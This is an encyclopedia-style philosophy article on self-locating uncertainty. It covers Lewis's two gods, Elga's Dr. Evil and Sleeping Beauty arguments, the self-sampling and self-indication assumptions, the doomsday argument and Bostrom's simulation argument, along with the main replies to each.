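# Indexical uncertainty: not knowing which observer, copy or simulated instance you are

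## What it means not to know who or when you are

Indexical uncertainty, which many philosophers call self-locating uncertainty, is uncertainty about who, where or when one is. The name comes from indexicals, words like "I", "here" and "now" whose reference depends on who says them, where and when. Most of it is trivial, as when someone wakes in the dark, doesn't know the time and looks at a clock. It becomes a philosophical problem because a person could in principle know every objective fact about the world and still not know which of its inhabitants they are. Philosophers disagree about what such a person is missing and how that person should divide their confidence among the inhabitants they might be.

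The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) introduces the subject with a story by the philosopher John Perry. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and attended to his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess."

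David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) uses an example to argue that ignorance like Perry's need not come from a lack of facts. Two gods inhabit the same world and know every true proposition about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, perhaps because both see every part of the world equally well.

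Lewis takes a proposition to be a set of possible worlds, the ones where it is true. His two gods know exactly which world is theirs, so they have no propositions left to learn. Yet the god who lives on the tallest mountain and throws manna would still learn something if he found out that he was that god. Lewis concludes that some knowledge consists in ascribing a property to oneself. The god comes to ascribe to himself the property of living on the tallest mountain, which he has and the other god lacks. Ordinary belief works the same way, because to believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it does.

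Lewis argues that the god knows even the proposition he would express by saying "I am on the tallest mountain". He doesn't know that his sentence expresses it, because the same words would have expressed something false if he had been the other god. Time raises the same difficulty. An insomniac may know that he lies awake through the whole night of 13 February 1978, and what each stretch of the night is like, and still wonder at 3:49 what time it is.

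Philosophers handle such cases with centred worlds, which are possible worlds with one individual and one time marked as "me, now". The gods' single world therefore yields at least two centred worlds, one for the god on each mountain. Lewis thought that decision theory needs very little change if credences (degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1) attach to centred worlds instead of plain ones.

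Some philosophers deny that these cases require a special kind of belief. Robert Stalnaker long worked with ordinary possible worlds, though he has since accepted a modified centred-worlds theory, as Ninan notes in *Self-Location and Other-Location*. Ofra Magidor, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever see only Frege's older puzzle of how someone can admire Mark Twain but not Samuel Clemens. Torre and Weber make the usual reply in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, which is that objective information alone can resolve Frege's cases but not the self-locating ones.

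### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Neither god has an obvious reason to favour one mountain over the other. Should each therefore be exactly half confident of being the manna-thrower? Adam Elga argues in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) that an even split is the only rational one in a closely related case.

Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has made a duplicate of Dr. Evil and put him in a replica of the battlestation, where his experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, including as he reads this message. The Force will treat the duplicate well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't. Dr. Evil knows the Force never misleads anyone.

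Dr. Evil might have planned to ignore such threats, on the grounds that a duplicate's troubles are not his own. Elga thinks the plan fails once the message arrives, because its reader can't tell whether he is on the moon or in the laboratory. Memories of an evil childhood don't help, since the duplicate has them too. Elga compares the case with that of O'Leary, who is stuck overnight in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes and remembers no earlier waking, he can't infer that it is 1:00, because he would remember none at 2:00 either.

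Elga's indifference principle is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the individuals at their centres are in states that feel exactly alike at the marked times. O'Leary should therefore give a credence of 1/2 to it being 1:00. Dr. Evil should give the same credence to being the duplicate, and he should surrender.

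Without the same-world condition, the principle would give equal credence to any two indistinguishable predicaments, even in different possible worlds. Elga calls this stronger principle absurd. You would have to think it as likely that you are a brain in a vat, in some world where such a brain has your experiences, as that you are living your actual life. Possible worlds can differ enormously in plausibility, and indifference only divides the credence you already give a world among the indistinguishable predicaments within it.

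Within one world, though, the number of brains in your state affects how confident you should be that you are one of them. Elga borrows an example from Hartry Field, in which a maintenance man who dusts brains in vats notices that they are all running a program called "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If very many of those brains are in his exact state, he should be confident that he is one of them. Nick Bostrom's argument about simulated minds relies on a similar principle. Elga admits to some discomfort with this result. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by stocking the battlestation with hundreds of brains in his own state, each due for torture if it surrendered, and the Force could have answered with thousands of its own, so that the fate of the Earth would depend on what Elga calls a "brain race".

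### Al, the coin and the coma

Elga doesn't rest the principle on intuition. The argument concerns a man named Al, whom researchers duplicate while he sleeps. Al and the duplicate wake the next morning in indistinguishable states. Elga adds a coin toss, with a 10% chance of heads, that has no effect on the duplication. It looks like a pointless complication, but it supplies a known probability from which to work out the unknown one. Al knows the whole protocol in advance, and Elga makes three claims about his credences when he wakes:

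- His credence in heads should be 10%, since he knew the chance beforehand and has learned nothing about the toss.
- Given that he is Al, his credence in heads should be 10%, since the duplication goes ahead in the same way on either result.
- Given that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads should again be 10%.

"Tails and I am Al" and "tails and I am the duplicate" are each nine times as likely as "heads and I am Al", so they are equally likely. Together they have a probability of 90%, so each has 45%. "Heads and I am Al" therefore has 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and I am the duplicate".

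| | I am Al | I am the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% |

Each column adds up to 50%. An appendix extends the reasoning to any pair of similar centred worlds.

Nearly all the controversy is about the premise that pairs heads with Al and tails with the duplicate. Elga supports it with a variant in which only one of them wakes. If the coin lands heads, the experimenters let Al wake and put the duplicate into a coma; if it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, which is exactly the information the premise assumes. Elga argues that the person who wakes should have the same credence in heads as the night before, because he has neither gained nor lost information relevant to the toss.

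For readers who doubt that the coma case matches the original one, Elga connects the two through a series of cases. In the first, both men wake, and the experimenters wait five minutes before putting one of them into the coma. Anyone still awake after that has learned exactly the information in question. The delay is then shortened to thirty seconds, and finally to nothing, which gives the coma case. Elga sees no point in the series at which the right answer could change.

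Elga argues that the man who wakes should not conclude from his memories of being Al that the coin landed heads. If he reasoned that way, he would wake up thinking "I made it!", and Al could foresee this the night before. Someone would wake up confident of heads however the coin landed, even though the chance of heads was only 10%.

### Is the even split compulsory?

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, accept the coma case as the right test and reject Elga's verdict on it. The man who wakes has lost some information, since he no longer knows that he is Al. He has also gained some, since he now knows that his identity and the toss go together. How far this should move him depends on how confident he would have been of being Al in the original case, where both men wake. Call that credence *a*. By Bayes' theorem, his credence in heads in the coma case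 should be

0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)).

If *a* is 0.5, this comes to 10%, as Elga requires. If *a* is 0.9, it comes to 50%, and if *a* is 0.99, to about 92%. Only 0.5 gives 10%, so Elga's premise holds only for someone who already splits his credence evenly, and the argument was meant to show that he should.

Elga replied to Azhar and colleagues by email that the argument isn't circular if one accepts the premise without defending it, provided the premise has some appeal of its own. Elga finds it appealing, but they don't. The "I made it!" point is probably the best evidence of its appeal, because it gives a reason not to trust the memories without mentioning equal credence. But it isn't quite neutral. If the real Al wakes at all, the coin did land heads, so a plan to trust his memories never misleads him. It misleads only the duplicate, and counting that against the plan already gives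 the duplicate's position some weight. The argument therefore fails as a proof for anyone who doesn't already share its starting point. The principle is still defensible as a default, and even Azhar and colleagues think it reasonable when there is no evidence either way. They also agree that Dr. Evil should surrender, assuming he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects indifference even as a default, because he thinks it confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, since she doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century is uncertain, because nobody is in a position to give it a precise probability. On this view, Al's question about who he is resembles the question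 about the nuclear attack, and if he answers it with exactly 1/2, he bases his decisions on a number that comes only from ignorance. Weatherson would represent Al's state of mind by a range of probabilities, such as 0.4 to 0.6, or even 0 to 1. Giving the same range to "I am Al" and "I am the duplicate" treats them symmetrically without assigning each a probability of 1/2.

Weatherson's diagnosis of the coma case follows from this, and a horse race illustrates it. Mack rolls a fair die to choose which of six horses to back. Jane, who knows nothing about horses, hears that Mack has won. Her credence that the die landed 2 was precisely 1/6, but she now knows that it landed 2 if and only if horse 2 won, so her credence becomes as vague as her credence that horse 2 won. Similarly, heads was merely risky for Al until he woke and learned that how the coin landed depends on who he is. He has no reason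 to raise or lower his credence in heads, but Weatherson denies that this is a reason to leave it unchanged.

Indifference also faces a mathematical objection. Suppose Dr. Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of someone and numbers them. Indifference requires the same credence for every number, and that credence can only be zero, although the credences ought to add up to 1. A defender can follow the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who gave up the addition rule for infinite lists because he thought an even spread over all the whole numbers was possible. Giving up the rule has a serious drawback, since something can then have probability 0 given each value of one unknown number and probability 1 given each value of another. Restricting indifference to finite cases doesn't avoid the problem, because Weatherson constructs a version in which infinitely many copies are possible but have probability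 zero.

The defender can better answer the horse race example by pointing out that horses differ in form, which Jane could in principle look up. Al's experience could give him no comparable evidence that he is more likely to be one man than the other. A probability range as wide as 0 to 1 would also give Dr. Evil almost no guidance for a decision he must make in ten minutes, though Weatherson accepts that consequence.

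In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) sees the missing form guide as the problem and draws the opposite lesson from it. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders about the time is only superficially uncertain about their location, because biological processes determined when they woke and each answer belongs to a different possible world. Dr. Evil's uncertainty is purely about location, since both candidates exist in the same world and no process made him one rather than the other. Sleeping Beauty's is a mixture, because the number of times she wakes depends on a coin toss. Equal credences over the faces of a die make sense because they reflect symmetries in the way it is thrown. Dr. Evil's case has no equivalent of the throw, so Adlam argues that any probabilistically consistent split is permissible and none is required. In *Against Many Worlds*, Adlam and Barandes (2026) make the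 same point against the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory, on which every outcome of a measurement happens in some branch, by comparing it to a dartboard at which nobody is throwing.

Adlam adapts an example in which experimenters make five copies of a person, randomly assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and feed each in proportion to its number for a year. On waking, each copy must bet on its own number. If the copies want the largest total winnings, they should all bet on 1, since two of the five will win. If they care about one another in proportion to body mass, and the copy numbered 10 weighs more than twice as much as a copy numbered 1, they should all bet on 10. Nothing they could learn would show either policy to be mistaken. Adlam infers that in practice a purely self-locating credence works as a "caring measure" of how much the bettor values what happens to each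 person the bettor might be.

David Builes, whose defence of indifference Adlam discusses, points out that none of the usual reasons for favouring one hypothesis over another, such as simplicity, can apply between such candidates. Builes takes this to support treating them equally. Adlam replies that if no reasons can apply, none can support equal treatment either. The two are at an impasse, but Adlam's position has a problem in Al's case. Adlam accepts, as Azhar and colleagues do not, that the man who wakes in the coma case is rationally required to have a particular credence in heads. Adlam rejects the step that carries this credence back to the case where both men wake. Elga designed the five-minute delay to protect that step. To reject it, Adlam has to say that Al can wake, form his credences and learn that he is still awake without being obliged to update by the ordinary rule.

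A defender can also doubt that the issue is whom one cares about. Dr. Evil knows that he cares about himself, and he wants to know whether he is the man on the moon or the man in the laboratory. If he can rationally assign a credence of one in a billion to being the duplicate, he can ignore the threat. But then the duplicate can ignore it too, because he has read the same message and reasoned in the same way.

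## Sleeping Beauty, and whether more observers make a hypothesis likelier

Dr. Evil knows how many people he might be. Often that number is uncertain, because it depends on what the world is like. Dividing credence evenly among the candidates within each world is then not enough, because one must also decide whether a world is more likely if it contains more people one might be.

Philosophers mostly argue about this through the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, brought to their attention. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after giving her a drug that erases her memory of Monday. Beauty knows all this. What should her credence in heads be when she wakes? She is in one of three positions:

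- H1: the coin landed heads and it is Monday.
- T1: the coin landed tails and it is Monday.
- T2: the coin landed tails and it is Tuesday.

Elga argues that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so T1 (tails and Monday) and T2 (tails and Tuesday) are equally likely. To compare T1 with H1 (heads and Monday), Elga supposes that the researchers toss the coin on Monday evening, which they could just as well do because they wake Beauty on Monday either way. If Beauty learns during the day that it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. Learning the day only ruled out T2, so H1 and T1 must have been equally likely beforehand. All three possibilities therefore have a probability of 1/3.

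David Lewis replied to Elga in 2001 with an argument for 1/2. On Sunday Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2. She already knew that she would wake, so waking gives her no evidence relevant to the coin. H1 therefore has 1/2, and T1 and T2 have 1/4 each. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, T2 drops out and her credence in heads rises to

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3,

even if the coin is still in a researcher's pocket. Lewis accepted this. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, quotes his explanation, which is that Beauty has gained evidence about the future: she is not now in it.

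Lewis's premise is that Beauty's credence in heads should stay at 1/2 when she wakes, and he rejects Elga's premise that it should be 1/2 once she knows it is Monday. Elga agrees that waking rules out no possible world, but argues that her credence should still change because what day it is is now relevant to whether the coin lands heads, as it wasn't on Sunday. On his view, her credence in heads should be 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday. Since she gives Monday a probability of 2/3, her overall credence in heads should be the weighted average, 1/3.

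Elga concedes that this conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, under which you should have a credence today if you are certain you will have it tomorrow without learning anything or suffering any mental mishap in between. On Sunday Beauty is certain that she will give heads a credence of 1/3 on Monday, yet she should give it 1/2. Elga takes her case as a counterexample to the principle. The conflict does little to weaken his argument because, as Bostrom points out, when Beauty wakes on Monday she can't tell whether the drug has already erased her memory of an earlier waking, and nobody should apply the principle where they suspect forgetting.

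### Bostrom's hybrid

Bostrom thinks Elga is wrong about what Beauty's credence in heads should be when she wakes, and that Lewis is wrong about what it should be once she learns that it is Monday. If tails led to a million further wakings instead of one, Elga's reasoning would imply that Beauty should wake with a credence in heads of 1 in 1,000,002. Lewis's would imply that she should wake with a credence of 1/2 and then become almost certain of heads on learning that it is Monday.

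In another variant, the researchers toss the coin ten times after Beauty first wakes, then wake her a million more times unless all ten tosses land heads. The chance of ten heads is 1 in 1,024. Bostrom calculates that if Beauty followed Lewis's reasoning, then once she knew this was her first waking, she would be 99.8% confident that all ten tosses would land heads, and she would be willing to bet heavily on it.

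Bostrom therefore proposes that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes and still 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday.

| | H1 | T1 | T2 | Heads, on learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elga's view | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis's view | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Hybrid view | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The last row seems to break the ordinary rule of updating. Under that rule, Beauty's new credence in heads should equal her old credence in heads given that it is Monday, which was 2/3. Bostrom replies that what she learns isn't quite "H1 or T1", because H1 and T1 are positions of someone who doesn't know what day it is. After the news she is in a new position, that of someone who knows it is Monday, and before the news she was certain she wasn't in it. Her old credence in heads given that position is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the rule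 doesn't constrain her new credence.

This reply technically keeps the rule, but it could be used to excuse any change of mind, because anyone who learns something moves from the position of not knowing it to that of knowing it. Bostrom says that such shifts are usually irrelevant and can be ignored. He makes an exception here mainly because the other two views have bad consequences.

The hybrid also makes Beauty's answer depend on how often the researchers run the experiment. If they run it once, her credence in heads when she wakes should be 1/2. If they run it in two successive weeks and she can't tell which week it is, it should be 5/12, and over thousands of weeks it approaches 1/3. Bostrom counts this limit in the view's favour, because in a long series about a third of her wakings follow heads. But the view implies that her credence about this week's coin should depend on whether there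 is an unconnected toss next week.

### Is being awake evidence?

Philosophers have not reached a consensus. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports that, of 429 respondents to this question in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 27.7% answered one-third, 18.7% answered one-half, and 53.6% gave some other response. Another 702 skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough to answer.

Recent papers have revisited Lewis's claim that Beauty learns nothing relevant by waking. Walleghem's doctoral thesis in mathematics, *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026), argues that "I am awake now" is evidence about the coin. Suppose each waking lasts eight hours. Over the 48 hours of the experiment, Beauty is awake for a sixth of the time if the coin landed heads and a third of the time if it landed tails. Being awake now is therefore twice as likely given tails, so by Bayes' theorem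 her credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

A halfer will object that Beauty could never have found herself asleep. Walleghem therefore adds an outsider, Prince Probability, who doesn't know what day it is and walks in on her at some moment. If he finds her asleep, his credence in heads should rise to about 56%, and if he finds her awake, it should fall to 1/3. Few would dispute his arithmetic. If she is awake, the two can talk. On Lewis's reasoning, the visit doesn't change Beauty's credence, because each of her possible wakings was equally likely to receive it. She stays at 1/2 and the Prince at 1/3, although neither knows anything about the coin that the other doesn't. A halfer can reply that the Prince might have found her asleep, while she could not have. It is still awkward that they can't settle their disagreement by sharing what they know.

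Zhang's *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends Lewis's figures, including the 2/3. Zhang argues that thirders who count wakings confuse an event's weight with its probability. If a game pays one coin for heads and two for tails, about a third of the winnings will come from heads, even though the probability of heads is 1/2. Zhang also argues that waking could count against heads only if Beauty might not wake when the coin lands heads, and she is certain to wake. Walleghem answers that "Beauty wakes at least once" and "Beauty is awake now" are different claims, and only the first was certain.

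Zhang discusses an example from Berry Groisman in which someone repeatedly tosses a fair coin, putting one green ball in a box for each heads and two red balls for each tails. The probability that a green ball goes in on a given toss is 1/2, but after many tosses the probability of drawing a green ball from the box is 1/3. Groisman thinks Beauty's question is more like asking about the draw, while Zhang thinks it is more like asking what goes in. The example doesn't settle their disagreement, which is about whether to treat Beauty's present waking as a draw.

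Zhang's objection to Elga's Monday step is weaker. Zhang argues that if the toss is on Monday evening, Beauty learns from "it is Monday" that the coin hasn't been tossed yet, which she doesn't learn if the toss was on Sunday. For a Sunday toss, Zhang calculates that Beauty's credence in heads should be 2/3 once she learns the day. But the calculation starts by giving H1 (heads and Monday) a probability of 1/2, which Elga denies. Zhang also seems to grant that, for a Monday-evening toss, her credence after learning the day should be 1/2. Since Zhang insists on ordinary updating, her credence on waking in that version would have to be 1/3, so her answer would depend on when a coin she never sees is tossed. Lewis avoided this by accepting 2/3 in both versions.

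Zhang compares thirders to the mathematician d'Alembert, who thought that "heads", "tails then heads" and "tails then tails" each had a probability of 1/3. The comparison doesn't fit Elga, who never applies indifference to all three positions at once. Walleghem illustrates this with a coin that has a 1/4 chance of landing heads, for which Elga's method gives heads a probability of 1/7 rather than 1/3.

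### From wakings to people

Bostrom replaces Beauty's second waking with a second person. If the coin lands tails, the researchers never wake Beauty again, but on Tuesday they create and wake a duplicate whose state is indistinguishable from hers on Monday. Elga's indifference principle covers people as well as times, so his argument still gives a credence of 1/3 in heads. The argument also works if, instead of a coin toss, the duplicate's existence depends on whether the trillionth digit of pi is even, provided that Beauty's prior credence in that is 1/2.

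The general question is how the number of observers should affect what you believe. Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002) discusses two rules for answering it. The first, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), is to reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class who actually exist. Your reference class is the set of observers among whom you count yourself, such as all humans. The second, the self-indication assumption (SIA), is to treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

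Let *P* be a possible world's prior probability, *R* the number of observers in it who belong to your reference class, and *E* the number of those who have exactly your evidence. The weight of each world is then

SSA: *P* × *E*/*R*

SIA: *P* × *E*

Each hypothesis's credence is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. SIA multiplies the prior by *R* to account for your existence, then by *E*/*R* to account for your particular evidence, so *R* cancels. The choice of reference class therefore doesn't affect SIA's credences, so long as the class includes everyone with your evidence.

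To apply SSA and SIA to Sleeping Beauty, we count wakings instead of people and use her wakings in the experiment as the reference class. Under SSA, heads has a weight of 1/2 × 1/1 and tails has 1/2 × 2/2, so her credence in heads is 1/2. Under SIA, the weights are 1/2 × 1 and 1/2 × 2, so her credence in heads is 1/3. Once she learns that it is Monday, only one waking in each world fits her evidence. Her credence in heads then becomes 2/3 under SSA, as Lewis says, and 1/2 under SIA, as Elga says.

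The SSA figures depend on excluding the rest of Beauty's life from the reference class. Suppose the class also includes 100 ordinary mornings on which she knows she isn't in the experiment. Heads then has a weight of 1/2 × 1/101 and tails 1/2 × 2/102, so her credence in heads on waking falls to about 34%. A halfer who relies on SSA needs a reason to exclude those mornings.

### The doomsday argument

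SSA has a disturbing implication for the future of humanity. Suppose that the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, that you initially find these equally likely, and that you are about the 100 billionth human. If the reference class is all humans, your chance of having that birth rank is 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large. The smaller total therefore becomes 1,000 times likelier than the larger.

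The same reasoning gives Lewis's 2/3. Beauty learns that she is at the first waking, which is more likely if there is one waking than if there are two, and you learn that you are early in human history. The result still depends on the prior probability. Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of the book, gives the smaller total a prior probability of only 5%, and learning that your birth rank is about 60 billion raises this to about 98%. The physicist Brandon Carter first thought of the argument, and the philosopher John Leslie first set it out clearly in print.

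Richard Gott's version of the doomsday argument leaves out the prior. Gott reasoned that if you observe something at no special moment in its existence, there is a 95% chance that it will last for between 1/39 and 39 times its current age from then on. When he saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old, so the formula gives it between about two and a half months and 312 years more. Applied to 60 billion past births, the formula predicts between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more. Bostrom rejects this version because it ignores everything else one knows. For example, a terrorist who has brought a truck of explosives to Stonehenge should not use its age to estimate how long it will last.

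Leslie's version is harder to dismiss. Bostrom compares it to drawing ball number 7 from an urn that is equally likely to hold ten numbered balls or a million. Drawing that ball makes it 99.999% likely that the urn holds ten. But nobody drew you from an urn, so Adlam's complaint about the dartboard applies here too. Another common objection is that a Cro-Magnon man could have used the argument and would have been badly wrong. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom replies that any method based on probability misleads some of its users. If every human who ever lives guesses that they are not among the first tenth of all humans, 90% will be right.

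The same chapter describes a case in which the shift disappears. Suppose you know that the universe contains a million civilizations of 200 billion people each and a million of 200 trillion each, and you don't know which kind humanity is. Most people live in the large ones, so finding yourself in the human species makes it 1,000 times more likely that humanity is large. Finding yourself among its first 200 billion members makes it 1,000 times less likely. The two effects cancel, leaving the probabilities you had from ordinary evidence about wars and asteroids. Merely suspecting that there are aliens isn't enough to remove the shift, because if you don't know what proportion of civilizations are small, your early birth rank is a reason to think that more of them are small than you had supposed.

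SIA cancels the shift without assuming that aliens exist. The larger total contains 1,000 times as many people, so your existence raises its odds against the smaller total by a factor of 1,000. Learning your birth rank then lowers those odds by the same factor. The formula gives this result in one step, because one person has your rank in either case. Philosophers first proposed SIA to cancel this shift.

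### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom objects to SIA with a story set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed the theory of everything to two candidates, and their evidence favors neither. On one theory the cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers, and on the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times likelier. SIA implies that the philosopher is right.

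A strong enough experimental result could overcome odds of a trillion to one. Bostrom's real-life version, about whether the universe is finite or infinite, is worse for the reasoning behind the 1/3 answer. An infinite universe would, with probability 1, contain infinitely many observers in exactly your state, so by that reasoning you should already be certain that the universe is infinite, and remain certain whatever astronomers measure.

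A thirder might try to accept 1/3 for Beauty and reject SIA for people. Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton treat the duplication of people differently from the duplication of one person's wakings. Bostrom answers that the number of times a single person wakes could also depend on which physical theory is true, so the presumption would return in a less realistic form. Halfers who follow SSA face a similar problem, because Beauty's 99.8% confidence in ten heads is also a prediction made without empirical evidence, and it concerns a coin whose chances everybody knows.

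### Does the reference class matter?

Astronomers who wonder how common life is face the philosopher's problem in practice, since their only example is a planet with observers on it. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a rule for them called Full Indexical Conditioning. (This Lewis is the astronomer Geraint Lewis.) An observer named Alice treats her evidence as having two parts: someone with exactly her memories exists, and a random draw from all existing observers picked her. The probability of her evidence is therefore

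P(Alice exists) × P(the draw picks Alice, given that she exists).

Suppose there are *M* observers and each has a tiny chance *ε* of being exactly like Alice. The chance that Alice exists (*εM*) times the chance that the draw picks her (1/*M*) is *ε*, so the size of the population makes no difference. Alice can rule out only those hypotheses on which there would probably have been no observers at all.

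Radford Neal's earlier rule keeps only the first part. Suppose Alice's prior for the chance that life arises on a suitable planet gives every order of magnitude equal weight. Under Neal's rule, her existence alone would make her 99.9% sure that this chance is above one in a thousand. The new rule avoids that presumption but keeps the doomsday shift. Only one position in human history has Alice's birth rank, so a longer history doesn't make her existence more likely, and the chance of drawing her still falls as the total number of people rises.

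Any rule that involves a random draw needs a reference class. Brewer and colleagues say that the draw needn't be a real event, just as one can give each of three doors a 1/3 chance of hiding a prize without knowing how anyone placed it. They also argue that the choice of class makes no difference to substantive conclusions, provided the class is large enough for the question. Suppose Alice was born in Wales and knows nothing else about the populations of Wales and the United States. Her birth is evidence that the Welsh make up a large share of the two populations together. If she began with every share equally likely, her credence that Wales is the larger country should rise from 1/2 to 3/4. Enlarging the class to the United Kingdom and North America should not change the substantive conclusion, because the Welsh share of the larger class equals the British share of it multiplied by the Welsh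 share of the British, and her birth is evidence that each of these is high.

This works as long as Alice knows nothing that ties those shares together, but in Bostrom's example of two million civilizations, she does. If her reference class is humanity, the smaller human total becomes 1,000 times more likely. If it is everyone in all the civilizations, the total is the same whether humanity is one of the small civilizations or one of the large ones, so her birth rank favours neither. Brewer and colleagues could say that humanity was too small a class for the question. But then the doomsday shift depends on what Alice knows about non-human observers, and she has to consider them to decide whether her class is large enough.

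## The simulation argument: from counting minds to believing you are simulated

Bostrom's best-known argument starts from the possibility that advanced civilizations run very many detailed simulations of people like their ancestors. If they do, most people with lives like ours might be simulated, and you might be one of them. Bostrom's *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) first works out what fraction of such people are simulated, then uses an indifference principle to turn that fraction into your credence that you are simulated.

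### Counting simulated people

An ancestor-simulation is a computer simulation of a civilization's past, detailed enough for the simulated people to be conscious. Bostrom assumes that such simulations are possible, on the grounds that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the workings of a human brain closely enough, perhaps down to individual synapses. The simulators would need little detail for distant stars and the inside of the Earth, and could fill in what someone sees through a microscope only when that person looks. Most of the computing would therefore go into simulating brains.

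Bostrom estimates that simulating the minds of everyone who has ever lived would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. (His inputs multiply out to about ten times that, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A computer with the mass of a large planet, built to designs that engineers already understand, might perform 10⁴² operations a second, enough to run an ancestor-simulation in a tiny fraction of a second. A "posthuman" civilization, one that has developed most of the technology that physics allows, might have a great many such computers.

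Let *x* be the product of three numbers:

- the fraction of civilizations at our level that survive to become posthuman
- the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations
- the average number of ancestor-simulations that each interested civilization runs.

If each simulation contains about as many people as an original history, there are *x* simulated people for every unsimulated one, so the simulated fraction is *x*/(*x* + 1). Suppose 1% of civilizations mature, 1% of those are interested in running simulations, and each of these runs a million. Then *x* is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, and the simulated fraction is 100/101, or about 99%.

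Because the third number could be enormous, the simulated fraction will be close to 1 unless one of the other two is tiny. Bostrom concludes that at least one of these statements is true:

1. Almost no civilizations at our level become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated.

The second statement requires remarkable agreement among civilizations. If each interested civilization runs a trillion simulations, *x* is still 100 when only one civilization in ten billion matures and takes an interest. Moral disapproval of simulating people who suffer wouldn't be enough, because each civilization would also have to stop its wealthy members from doing it anyway.

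The formula has a gap because it assumes that the civilizations that run simulations had about as many people in their early history as the others. If the civilizations that never mature were vastly more populous, most people could be unsimulated even though all three statements were false. Bostrom's website *The Simulation Argument* lists a later paper that patches the argument in two ways, each of which preserves the conclusion.

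### From the fraction to yourself

The second part of the argument rests on Bostrom's "bland indifference principle". If you know that a fraction *f* of people with human-type experiences are simulated, and you have no information about whether you are one of them, your credence in being simulated should be *f*.

This principle is broader than Elga's, which covers only people whose states feel exactly alike. Few simulated people would be exact duplicates of anyone, so the argument needs the broader principle. Bostrom supports it with an analogy. Suppose 60% of people carry a certain sequence in their "junk" DNA, and it has no known connection with anything they could observe about themselves. Unless you have had your DNA sequenced, your credence in carrying it should be 60%, even though the carriers lead different lives from you and from one another.

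Bostrom adds that if almost everyone is simulated and everyone bets on being simulated, almost everyone will win. A critic of indifference needn't accept that this settles what each person should believe. Adlam considers a high credence in being simulated permissible but not required, for the same reason as in Dr. Evil's case.

Bostrom thinks the principle behind his simulation argument is much weaker than the one behind the doomsday argument, because it spreads your credence only over groups you might belong to for all you know. The doomsday argument also counts people in other centuries, and you know you aren't one of them.

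Bostrom's argument shows that at least one of the three statements is true, but not that we are simulated. He suggests giving each statement a credence of about a third, so your credence in being simulated would also be about a third. On his website, he says that we lack grounds for ruling out any of them. He does think the argument rules out the popular view that our descendants will run many ancestor-simulations if it is combined with confidence that we aren't in one.

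### Does an unsimulated person have better evidence?

In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson (2003) is willing to grant that most people like us are simulated, and disputes only the inference that you are therefore probably simulated. You may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and still be sure that you do, because your evidence about yourself outweighs the statistics. The indifference principle therefore applies only if nothing in your evidence bears on whether you are simulated.

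Weatherson doubts that this condition holds. When an unsimulated woman sees a dagger, her evidence may include the fact that there is a dagger in front of her, as it would on the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view of evidence. A simulated woman with the same experience would lack that evidence. Their evidence also differs on W. V. O. Quine's view that evidence consists in the stimulation of the sense organs, because only the unsimulated woman has eyes. The simulated woman wouldn't notice that anything was missing, but Weatherson sees no reason to think that people always know what their evidence is.

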